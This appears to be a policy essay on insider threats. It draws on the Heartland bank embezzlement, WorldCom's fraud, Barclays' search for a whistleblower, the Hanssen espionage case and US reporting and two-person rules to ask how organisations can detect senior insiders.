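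Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement by a bank officer, and in August 2024 a judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $54 million. The FBI recovered about $8 million, according to the Department of Justice, and a court awarded it to the shareholders. The board prevented a larger loss by refusing the $18 million, but all ten wires had gone out before anyone told a regulator.

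### Board approval for large wires

The inspector general's main suggestion for preventing such a case was tiered approval, an idea that came from a senior bank regulator. Who must approve a payment would depend on its size and on who requests it. For example, an officer's request above a set amount would go to the board. Another senior regulator said that any exception to the wire policy should also have gone to the board. The inspector general agreed that board approval might have stopped the fraud, but did not formally recommend it. The two formal recommendations were to tell banks more about cryptocurrency scams and to train examiners to recognise them.

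Tiered approval would have added very little work at Heartland. With a $1 million threshold, all ten of Hanes's wires would have gone to the board, starting on 30 May, and in April 2022 the directors would have had only one wire to review.

Tucker doubts that the board could have prevented the fraud. Someone might say the directors should not have trusted Hanes, he told Engen, "but how do you run a bank and not trust your president?" Small banks do work that way, but tiered approval doesn't require directors to distrust anyone. If every large wire goes to the board, directors can ask about one without accusing anyone.

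A better objection is that the directors might have approved the wires. Three of the nine worked for the bank, and the other six were farmers and local business owners. The chairman, Tucker's father, thought of Hanes as a star quarterback who never lost. The directors accepted Hanes's story about the young borrower, and might well have accepted a similar one on 30 May. That would have been harder by 14 June, when he wanted to send $10 million in a single wire from a bank with $13.7 million in capital.

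Tiered approval also fails if staff ignore it, as they ignored the daily limit. Heartland could have reduced this risk by asking its correspondent bank to reject any large wire that an outside director had not confirmed by telephone, because Hanes had no authority over that bank's staff. Lawyers who spoke to Engen also wanted boards to approve unusual borrowing. That might have worked even better at Heartland, because Hanes could not have sent most of the money without the loans.

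### The "dominant official" label

Bank examiners described Hanes as a "dominant official" in 2017 and again in 2022. The FDIC's examination manual defines a dominant official as a person with material influence over virtually all decisions about a bank's policies and operations. The examiners also judged Heartland's controls and board oversight to be adequate, and gave the bank an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal Reserve staff told the inspector general that many small banks have a dominant official and that this is not necessarily a cause for concern.

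Examiners applied the label late or not at all at two banks that failed later, both in Chicago and under FDIC supervision. Pulaski Savings Bank failed in January 2025 with at least $20.7 million of customers' deposits missing from its main accounting system. A contractor updating the bank's ledger had confirmed in December 2024 that the deposits were missing, according to Reg Report's *Impaired capital, not necessarily fraud, tagged as cause for Chicago bank’s failure* (2025). The failure cost the insurance fund about $28 million, or 62% of the bank's assets. The inspector general has not named fraud as the cause.

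Pulaski's chief executive was also its finance chief and chief credit officer, and in 2023 was responsible for writing the board minutes and making sure the auditors' concerns were addressed. When the chief executive was unexpectedly absent during that year's examination, the bank could not produce its board minutes or its audit policy. Examiners called the chief executive a "key person", meaning someone whose loss would harm the bank, but not a "dominant official", because they did not think the chief executive had material influence over operations. That judgment seems inconsistent with the chief executive's duties. FDIC staff conceded in the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026) that the "dominant official" label would have been appropriate in hindsight, but said it would not have changed how they supervised the bank.

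The FDIC had faced this problem before, at Enloe State Bank in Texas. In 2020 the FDIC's inspector general found that examiners had been slow to identify the bank's president as a dominant official, and the agency revised its manual in response. The manual now requires examiners who find a dominant official to describe the risks and any controls that limit them, raise any concerns with the board, and consider the effect on the bank's ratings.

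Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust failed in January 2026 after years of risky lending. In April 2025, examiners labelled the bank's chairman, who was also its chief executive, a dominant official. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Failed Bank Review* (2026) concludes that examiners could have applied the label as early as 2022, but finds no evidence that this would have materially changed the FDIC's supervision or addressed the cause of the failure. The evidence supported the conclusion that senior officials at the bank had misused their positions and engaged in self-dealing, but it did not suggest that this contributed significantly to the insurance fund's loss of about $20 million.

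Heartland is the clearest case of a senior insider destroying a bank, and examiners had applied the "dominant official" label there almost six years before the failure. Applying the label sooner or more consistently would achieve little unless examiners also changed what they checked. In 2019 they told Heartland's board to document its annual review of the wire limits, and the board did so, but in 2023 staff ignored the limits when Hanes asked them to. At a bank with a dominant official, examiners could ask to see the last few requests from that person that a subordinate refused. If the bank cannot find any, requiring a second signature may offer little protection.

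## WorldCom and Barclays: reports about top executives and what became of them

Employees at Heartland sent every large wire their chief executive asked for. At WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, several managers refused the finance chief's orders, but the fraud continued until internal auditors reported it to a director in 2002. In June 2016, the board of Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a senior recruit, and the chief executive had the bank's security staff try to identify the writer.

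### Costs recorded as assets

WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data. A company has to subtract running costs like these from its profit straight away, but if it buys a cable, it can record it as an asset and spread the cost over the years it expects to use it. From early 2001, WorldCom's finance staff moved line costs into asset accounts, in amounts that employees said the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had decided.

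Suppose a company spends $800 million on line costs. It should subtract the full amount from that year's profit. If it instead records the costs as an asset with a ten-year life (an invented figure), it subtracts only $80 million that year and overstates its profit by $720 million.

WorldCom first announced $3.852 billion of improper transfers. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by three directors who joined the board after the fraud, put the line costs recorded as assets at about $3.5 billion and all false or unsupported entries since 1999 at more than $9 billion. The table shows the effect on the capital spending figures that Sullivan gave the board.

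| Quarter | Reported to the board | Actually spent | False share of reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $2,235m | $1,691m | 24% |
| Q2 2001 | $2,033m | $1,473m | 28% |
| Q3 2001 | $1,786m | $1,044m | 42% |
| Q4 2001 | $1,785m | $944m | 47% |
| Q1 2002 | about $1,250m | $462m | about 63% |

The false share grew because managers cut real spending while the transfers continued. By spring 2002, people in the operations group, who did nearly all the spending, were asking where the rest was going. One of them prepared a slide for the May board meeting that separated their budget from $2.5 billion labelled "Corporate". Sullivan persuaded the group's head to remove the breakdown.

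### The managers who refused

Steven Brabbs, a finance director in England, learned in April 2000 that head office had reduced his unit's line costs by $33.6 million, using an earlier method that used up money set aside for future bills. Head office said Sullivan had ordered the change, but would not explain it. Brabbs refused to put it in the British statutory accounts. He flagged it in a footnote on a slide when the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, visited in May, and he raised it with the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. In October he was still asking head office to justify or reverse it.

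Ebbers did ask about the footnote. Sullivan replied that the change came from a review of the accounts in question, and Ebbers let the matter drop. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen or any employee told the board or its audit committee about the improper entries before 2002. (An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors.)

Other managers refused too. David Schneeman, the acting finance chief of a subsidiary, would not make a $50 million entry, so head office made it. Dolores DiCicco, who ran finance for the wireless division, refused several times to make a $150 million entry and told her staff not to accept orders to make it. A manager in the general accounting department made it anyway. He told the investigators that he did not remember making the entry, and that requests for large, round entries were not unusual.

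These refusals show a weakness in dual control that Heartland's staff never tested. A second person's refusal does little good if the executive can ask someone else. If nine in ten accountants would refuse to make a false entry, and each decides independently, an executive who can ask ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one who agrees (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A refusal should therefore block the entry until someone outside the executive's control has reviewed it.

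Many employees who suspected the accounting was wrong went along with it because they expected to lose their jobs if they refused. One was worried about an allocation but made it anyway, because dismissal could have jeopardised his immigration status. Staff in the property accounting group told the investigators they had nowhere to complain, because their superiors were requesting or making the entries and they knew Internal Audit reported to Sullivan.

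### Cynthia Cooper's audit

Cynthia Cooper headed Internal Audit, and her team nearly discovered the fraud six months before exposing it. In December 2001 the team received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of capital spending to "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. An audit manager asked what the money was for. The investigators could not establish what answer he received, but the final audit report showed only $174 million and mentioned line costs in a footnote. The team was not auditing the financial statements at the time, mainly to avoid duplicating Andersen's work, although one employee said the team also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

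In late May 2002 the team brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to include the accounting. Beresford and colleagues heard conflicting explanations for these changes, including Sullivan's abusive behaviour towards Cooper over another audit. Ebbers had resigned in April, and KPMG had replaced Andersen as outside auditor.

On 29 May an employee told the auditors about "prepaid capacity" entries of roughly $800 million a quarter, which he said he did not understand. The controller, David Myers, soon began sending Cooper emails questioning the need for the audit. Around the second week of June, Sullivan asked her team to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, saying that management had some things to "clean up" in a planned restructuring. Waiting might well have hidden the problem, since Sullivan later proposed writing off the entries in that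 restructuring.

Cooper's team carried on, and Gene Morse, an audit manager, searched the computerised journal. He quickly found an entry because the amounts were so large and round. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked the accountant who had made one of the entries what it was for. She sent them to her director, who sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

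By then Cooper had told Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee, and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit, neither of whom worked for Sullivan. Both encouraged her to continue, though they wanted more information before going to the full committee. On 19 June Malone told Sullivan that the committee had to hear about it. Sullivan met Bobbitt the next morning and asked for the rest of the week to look for other costs that WorldCom should have recorded as assets. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day.

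Sullivan argued that the costs should be matched with revenue the network would earn later. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable and thought KPMG might not understand the industry. The committee gave him until Monday 24 June to justify his position in writing. That day, KPMG rejected his theory and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The board dismissed Sullivan and obtained Myers's resignation. On 25 June, WorldCom disclosed the problem to the public and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of listed companies. The SEC sued WorldCom the next day, and the company filed for bankruptcy in July.

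The announcement came 27 days after the first mention of prepaid capacity and 26 months after Brabbs began asking questions. The auditors could read the ledger, which Brabbs could not do for most of the company, and they could reach a director who was willing to act. KPMG's arrival probably also helped, because Malone had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend. Sullivan got a hearing, but he could not postpone the meeting.

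The investigators could not interview Sullivan, Myers or Ebbers, so the accounts of conversations with the three men come mostly from the other people involved, although the ledger entries do not depend on anyone's memory.

WorldCom's system of oversight does not deserve credit. From 1999 to 2001 the audit committee met three to five times a year, usually for about an hour. The company had 3,111 employees for every internal auditor, compared with 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. In *Restoring Trust*, the court's monitor, Breeden, later set out governance reforms that WorldCom had to adopt unless the court excused it.

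### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and three of its provisions concern reports like these.

Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors, who hire and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to submit them confidentially and anonymously. It can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Under these rules, WorldCom's property accountants could have complained to the audit committee instead of Sullivan. But the rules cover only complaints about accounting and auditing, so a company could comply fully without having such a route for complaints about hiring or a safety test.

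Section 307 required the SEC to write rules for companies' lawyers. Under those rules, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, other independent directors or the full board. The lawyer can skip the first step if it would be futile.

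This duty begins only when a lawyer has evidence, so a lawyer could avoid it without breaking the rule by asking no questions, as an episode at WorldCom suggests. In August 2001 an employee asked about the tax effects of the $150 million entry that DiCicco had refused. The question reached the company's general tax counsel, who had a subordinate tell the employee that they knew about the entry and to "leave it alone". The tax counsel later told Beresford and colleagues that he was not familiar with the entry.

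Section 806 bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain related offences. Unlike the older banking law, it protects people who tell only a supervisor or someone else in the company with authority to investigate. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor and win reinstatement, back pay and some other damages. American courts have generally refused to apply the section to people working abroad, so it might not have helped Brabbs.

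### Do hotlines and retaliation claims work?

Many companies meet section 301 with a telephone hotline or web form, often run by a contractor. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses one contractor's records for roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in them. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so this does not prove that hotlines prevent trouble. But it does suggest that a board should worry about a hotline that nobody uses. The finding is weak evidence about executives, because hotline reports are mostly about ordinary personnel matters.

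Some hotlines do not work. Soltes sent inquiries to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies for *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). He ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a broken website, at about a fifth of them, and around a tenth did not respond promptly. An audit committee could find such faults by making a few test calls itself.

The evidence on retaliation is more discouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they were fired, quit under duress or were given significantly different duties. The figure leaves out people who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better, and most of the period studied was before the Act.

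Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined claims from the first three years of section 806. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Department of Labor's initial stage and 6.5% of those they took to its administrative judges. Some claims were surely weak, and employers may have settled strong ones, so these rates do not measure how often companies retaliated. Moberly also found that officials often misapplied the burden of proof in the employer's favour and interpreted the law's limits strictly.

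The law has since become more favorable to employees. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 90 to 180 days. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held that employees need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to its decision to act against them. So Moberly's rates are a poor guide to claims brought today. Even so, employees can bring a claim only after they have lost something, and someone deciding whether to report a finance chief has to weigh that probable loss against the chance of compensation later.

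Paying whistleblowers may encourage reporting more than protecting them does. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

### The search for "John Q. Public"

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. On 21 June 2016 a director received a letter signed "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior executive whom Barclays had recently hired, the recruitment process, and how Staley had dealt with earlier concerns about that person at a previous employer. Barclays' compliance department received the letter the same day and treated it as whistleblowing. On 24 June the New York office received a second letter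 with similar complaints, from people who said they worked for the bank.

According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main bank regulators, Staley had a copy of the first letter by 23 June and emailed it to a friend outside the bank. On 28 June he asked Group Security, which investigated threats to Barclays, to identify the author. At a meeting the next day with the general counsel and the heads of compliance and human resources, he was advised not to try. He accepted this, and the bank's whistleblowing team told Group Security that tracing the author was not acceptable.

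On 8 July compliance told Staley by telephone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in these circumstances. Staley took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later, without telling compliance, he told Group Security that he had clearance to resume the search.

Security staff sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States who had contacts in law enforcement. By 27 July those contacts had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. Group Security then tried but failed to get video footage of the purchase, and the search ended in early August with the author still unidentified.

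American officials may have helped because Barclays misled them. According to findings by New York's Department of Financial Services, described in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019), Barclays told a postal inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". The letter was about a hire, and there was no evidence of a crime.

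The board learned of the search in early 2017, when an employee raised a concern about the bank's whistleblowing procedures, according to Barclays' *Statement re FCA and PRA investigations* (2017). The board hired an outside law firm, put the deputy chairman in charge of the inquiry and notified the regulators. The public found out on 10 April 2017, eight months after the search ended.

Like Cooper's findings, the letter reached people whom the suspect did not control. Staley did not stop compliance from investigating it, and by September compliance had found nothing improper. But Staley could also instruct Group Security, a separate team that could trace people, whereas Sullivan could only ask Bobbitt and Malone for time. An independent recipient protects the inquiry, but the reporter may still be exposed if the executive can order other investigators to identify them.

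Group Security had reason to check Staley's claim because, in Hamblin's account, the head of the whistleblowing team had told the security chief not to resume the search without express approval from compliance. A call to compliance on 11 July would have revealed the mistake. Compliance had also kept no written record of its advice to Staley, which made the mistake more likely. Companies have legitimate reasons to trace leaks, as OpenAI has tried to do, but security staff should get written approval from someone the report does not concern before any search for an anonymous reporter.

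### Staley's defence and the penalties

Staley said he had been trying to protect a colleague from an unfair attack and had honestly believed that he was allowed to identify the author. Barclays' board accepted this. His explanation had some merit, because the bank's policy covered only employees, the letter claimed to come from a shareholder, and Staley thought the author was a former colleague from another company. The rules that extended whistleblowing protection to "any person" took effect on 7 September 2016, a month after the search ended.

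This defence is weak because nobody could tell whether an anonymous author was an employee without first identifying them. Partly for that reason, the whistleblowing team treated internal and external reports alike. Staley also thought that the same people had probably written both letters, and he accepted that the policy might protect whoever wrote the second. Finding out who wrote one letter could therefore have exposed a protected author of the other. Because the complaint was partly about Staley, he was the wrong person to judge it malicious, particularly as he believed some of the older allegations about the recruit were true.

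The accounts differ on whether he tried to find out who wrote the second letter. The FCA found that he never did, but Barclays said that his first request covered both letters, and New York's findings agree with Barclays.

The FCA found that Staley had negligently breached his duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. It set his fine at 10% of his relevant annual income of about £4.6 million, then reduced it by 30% to £321,200 because he settled early. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other main bank regulator, fined him £321,230, according to its *Final Notice* (2018). The two fines totalled £642,430, about 14% of his annual income. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*, but he kept his job.

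New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018 but did not fine Staley. It found that several senior managers had failed to follow the whistleblowing policy, as Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) reports. The regulator also criticised Barclays for exempting its most senior managers and directors, including Staley, from annual whistleblowing training. These were the people most likely to be the subject of a serious report.

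According to the Bank of England, British regulators required Barclays to report to them annually until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers and any attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers. Executives therefore had reason to expect that the regulators would learn of a search. But Staley's second search lasted less than four weeks, so an annual report could have arrived months after a similar search had succeeded. Telling the regulators before a search begins would protect whistleblowers better.

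## Robert Hanssen and the reporting duties of staff with secret clearances

In August 1990 Mark Wauck, an FBI agent, told a supervisor in the Chicago office that his sister's husband, Robert Hanssen, had unexplained cash at home. The supervisor had no procedure for handling the report, unlike the department that received the letter about Barclays' new executive. Hanssen, also an FBI agent, had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979. The FBI arrested him ten and a half years after Wauck's warning.

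The main public account of the Hanssen case is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), a short summary of a much longer secret report. Hanssen worked mostly in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union and spied in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. He revealed the identities of dozens of human sources and contributed to the execution of at least three. The KGB (the main Soviet intelligence service) and its successors paid him more than $500,000.

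Hanssen never rose higher than head of a headquarters unit, but he supervised other agents and had very wide access. In 1987 he returned as a supervisor to the unit that analysed Soviet intelligence. He later said its broad access had made the job "overwhelmingly attractive".

### Five warnings

Colleagues and relatives noticed a good deal:

| When | What someone noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
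| About 1987 | Hanssen disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing | A supervisor heard of it but took no formal action; colleagues tried informally to limit his access |
| 1990 | His wife found $5,000 in cash in a drawer | The Chicago supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns |
| 1992–94 | He hacked into colleagues' computers | He said he was exposing a security flaw, and nobody questioned it |
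| 1992–94 | He told British intelligence about a secret investigation, against management's decision | It hurt his prospects of promotion, but he kept his access |
| 1995–2000 | He tried to install password-breaking software on an FBI computer | He told the security manager he needed it to connect a colour printer |

Wauck and the supervisor remember their conversation very differently. The inspector general believes Wauck said enough to justify a follow-up, but no rule required the supervisor to pass the information on, and no office collected such reports. None of Hanssen's security breaches appeared in his personnel or security file.

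Separate, unrecorded warnings are easy to dismiss. To use invented numbers, suppose that one agent in 10,000 is a spy, and that a spy is three times as likely as an honest agent to be involved in each event in the table. One event raises the chance that the agent is a spy to about 3 in 10,000, and a supervisor who knows only of that event might reasonably let it go. All five multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to about 1 in 42. The true figure would be lower because the events are not independent, since a careless but loyal agent might commit several breaches. Still, a 1 in 42 chance would justify reading an agent's computer logs, though not making an accusation, since 41 of every 42 agents with such a record would be innocent.

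The inspector general recommended that the FBI keep a central record of such information and let its spy hunters consult it directly.

### The wrong suspect

In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a KGB spy who was reportedly more damaging than Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994. It decided early that the spy also worked at the CIA, and concentrated on one officer there. The inspector general considers the initial choice understandable. But a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence, and the FBI squad still became convinced that the officer was the spy, partly because the officer sometimes behaved ambiguously.

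Several senior FBI managers doubted that the CIA officer under suspicion was the spy. The FBI nevertheless sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that included none of these doubts, and asked whether the department could prosecute. It also didn't tell the department about important weaknesses in the case. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the FBI identified Hanssen, and the FBI later exonerated the CIA officer.

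During this search the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them. Poor records had made it easier not to investigate employees. In 1986 the FBI had set up a task force to find out how Moscow had identified its two best KGB sources, but the task force could not work out which FBI employees had access to the two cases. It therefore investigated none of them, and then reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

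CIA investigators also worked on the case, but they were not equal partners and could not correct the FBI's mistake. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended that officials from other agencies take turns in a senior post in the FBI's counterespionage section. It also recommended written rules for removing possible suspects from work on an investigation. Like the bank rule that excludes a suspected director, such rules help only once somebody suspects the right person.

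### Searches that nobody checked

In spring 1999 Hanssen was on loan to the State Department, with a computer connected to the FBI's case database. While searching it, he came across files from the investigation into his own spying. Agents had put many of these files there by mistake or because they were poorly trained. Within a day Hanssen had the name of the CIA officer whom investigators suspected instead of him, and he decided to warn the KGB.

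Hanssen made thousands of searches for information he had no reason to see. He also searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The database could record these searches, and Justice Department regulations required an audit function, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have flagged him for investigation. This sounds right even allowing for hindsight, because some honest employees would look up their own names out of curiosity, but hardly any would also look up Hanssen's drop sites.

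In late 2000, the FBI received information that exposed Hanssen, and this time it hid its suspicions from him. It offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him in February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians.

Hanssen told the FBI that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was high. He may have said this to shift blame to the FBI, and the inspector general did not believe another of his claims, that guilt had made him stop spying in 1991. But he did act as if the risk was low, depositing KGB cash in an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

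By 2003 the FBI had introduced random polygraph (lie detector) tests and created a security division, but its database was still insecure. GCN (2007) reported that the inspector general found in a follow-up review that computer security was better but some improvements were incomplete or missing.

### Insider-threat programmes and the duty to report colleagues

An insider-threat programme aims to prevent, notice and handle harm by people with authorised access. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) requires one at every American agency that uses classified computer networks. President Obama signed the order after WikiLeaks published large numbers of classified documents. Each agency must also put a senior official in charge of protecting classified information. A task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sets minimum standards, develops policy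 on auditing and monitoring users, and independently assesses the agencies' programmes. Under this system, an agency should no longer wait for an allegation before checking its logs.

Individual employees have duties too. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, people with access to classified information must report certain behaviour by others with such access:

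- unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements
- unexplained wealth or excessive debt
- alcohol abuse
- illegal use or misuse of drugs
- apparent mental health problems that may affect someone's ability to protect secrets
- crime
- misuse of government property or computer systems
- anything else that raises doubts about whether the person should keep their access

Anyone who fails to report can lose their own access. The duty covers contractors as well as officials, but not the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges.

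This list would probably cover all five warnings about Hanssen today. He did not drink heavily, use drugs or spend conspicuously at home, so the items about rule-breaking and computer misuse would have mattered most. *SEAD 3 reporting requirements aid security, counterintelligence efforts* (Porterfield, 2024) gives an example in which unexplained wealth is easier to spot. A federal employee in Texas stole $109 million from a programme for military families and bought more than 80 vehicles.

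Under SEAD 3, reports go to the agency head or someone the head has designated. This would have helped Wauck, who needed an office that had to take him seriously, but it is awkward if the suspect is the agency head. SEAD 3 does not name another recipient for that case.

The government has also been replacing occasional background checks with continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone has a clearance. Hanssen had one background reinvestigation in 25 years, which raised red flags that the FBI did not resolve. Continuous vetting might have caught his heavy debts in the late 1990s, but it would have missed the cash he kept in a gym bag in his closet. Continuous vetting does not remove the need for people to report their colleagues, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade publication.

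### Why colleagues keep quiet

According to a briefing on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, co-workers said after several espionage cases that they had noticed unusual behaviour but did not know how to report it or to whom. ClearanceJobs says the directive's phrase "agency heads or designees" also leaves some people unsure whom to tell.

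Not knowing where to report suspicions is also the least embarrassing explanation for staying silent about a colleague who turns out to be a spy. Wider research on workplace misconduct points to fear of retaliation and reluctance to report superiors, and telling staff more clearly where to report would solve neither. At the FBI, Hanssen's subordinates could see that he mishandled secrets but did not tell his bosses. Wauck knew whom to tell, but his report led to no action.

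It is also unclear how much the duty to report achieves. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that personnel security relies heavily on customs and procedures with little empirical evidence behind them. Even a successful programme would be hard to recognise, because nobody can count the spies it deterred.

### Removal before guilt is settled

The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* sets out the rules for a programme that covers people who work with American nuclear weapons or large quantities of the materials used to make them, and people in some other jobs that could cause comparable harm. Each year, everyone in the programme has a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, along with random drug and alcohol tests.

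Participants must report any sign that a colleague may be unreliable. They can report it to a supervisor, the programme's management official, or one of the site's designated medical staff, so an employee who distrusts their managers can go to the site's psychologist instead.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive duties immediately and tell the management official within 24 hours. The person may not enter areas containing nuclear material, even with an escort. Under the rule, temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay.

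Suppose a technician sees a colleague bypass a safety procedure and then lie about it. The supervisor takes the colleague off duty that day without having to prove anything. The management official looks into what happened and must notify the colleague in writing within five business days. If there was a good explanation, the colleague goes back to work. If not, the case goes to the site's senior federal manager, who may revoke the colleague's certification. The colleague then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge from another office, and can then appeal to an under secretary.

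This order of events makes it much easier to act on a weak suspicion, because paid removal harms an innocent person less than dismissal, though it still does some harm. The rule sets no maximum length for a temporary removal and requires any doubt to be resolved against the employee. At a hearing, the employee has to show that the revocation was clearly wrong or that there are extraordinary circumstances. When the government revised the rule in 2018, one commenter objected that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* records the reply that every removal must now relate to a listed type of behaviour. This only partly answers the objection, because the last item on the list is any unusual conduct that tends to show someone is unreliable.

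The programme is also less suited to senior suspects. A supervisor can remove a subordinate within minutes, but a subordinate who suspects a supervisor can only report it and hope that someone acts. If the suspect is the site's senior manager, they are also the person who would normally decide on revocation.

The programme's legal future is slightly uncertain. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) gave the programme's rules a renewable five-year expiry date. The department withdrew this in July after objections, but a companion proposal could still lead to the same result, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

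### The NSA's two-person rule

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked many files about its surveillance programmes. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule, which required a second employee to approve any access to sensitive information. Inspectors then spent years checking whether the NSA had put it into practice.

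The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016) examined seven measures to control privileged access and found that the NSA had at least partly carried out four. These included two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, according to Government Executive (2017). The NSA had not fully monitored privileged users or effectively reduced the numbers of privileged users and of staff authorised to transfer data. The NSA's own inspector general later found that the agency had not properly implemented the two-person rule either, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported that some data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person controls six years after the Snowden leaks.

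The first audit counted partial implementation as a success, which may explain much of the disagreement. Heartland's staff followed their dual control rule, but it failed because the second person worked for the thief. The NSA had not fully implemented the rule, despite strong political pressure and a very large security budget.

Cutting the number of privileged users may matter just as much. Suppose each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented number) of being willing to steal secrets. The chance that at least one is willing is 63% with 1,000 administrators and about 10% with 100. The nuclear programme similarly requires managers to consider, before they nominate an additional type of job for inclusion, whether tighter controls could make this unnecessary, and to adopt those controls if practicable.

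### False suspicion, dissent and privacy

The CIA officer's case shows how much harm a false suspicion can do, and wide screening would create many milder cases. After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers wanted random polygraph tests, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because of false positives. Spies are so rare that most people who failed such a test would probably be innocent. Defenders of screening can reply that the FBI's earlier policy of trusting its staff contributed to people's deaths. That is a strong argument for checking logs and bank accounts, but a weaker one for polygraphs, because they might not have caught Hanssen.

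Reporting duties may also discourage dissent. In July 2013, a month after Snowden's first leaks, FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013) described the 2011 order amid unease about privacy and restrictions on whistleblowers. The wording of the rules gives some grounds for concern, though this is not evidence that anyone kept quiet as a result. SEAD 3 makes unwillingness to follow rules reportable, and the nuclear programme's list includes disobeying work directives and hostility towards authority. An engineer who angrily refuses an unsafe order could fit both descriptions, and a senior insider could use them to get rid of someone who asks awkward questions.

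The 2011 order partly addresses this by barring insider-threat programmes from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a whistleblower targeted by a programme must rely on other laws.

The monitoring is also intrusive. People with top secret access must report marriages, foreign bank accounts and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Nuclear workers must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, which could tempt some of them to avoid a doctor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replies that prompt reporting gets people help before a problem grows. This argument is more convincing when people expect to keep their pay and return to work.

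### What depends on state power

Much of this system depends on the government's control of secrets. The U.S. Code requires the president to set procedures for access to classified information, so the government can require staff to take polygraphs, disclose their finances and get approval for travel as conditions of a job. It can also obtain warrants for wiretaps and prosecute spies. A private company can do few of these things. American law generally bars private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, and a company cannot stop a competitor from hiring someone it has dismissed.

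Companies with cleared staff must also follow the government's rules in SEAD 3, and DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, checks whether they comply. But the duty to report colleagues applies to people who hold clearances or government-designated sensitive positions, so it would not normally cover someone at an AI developer who handles only unclassified model weights.

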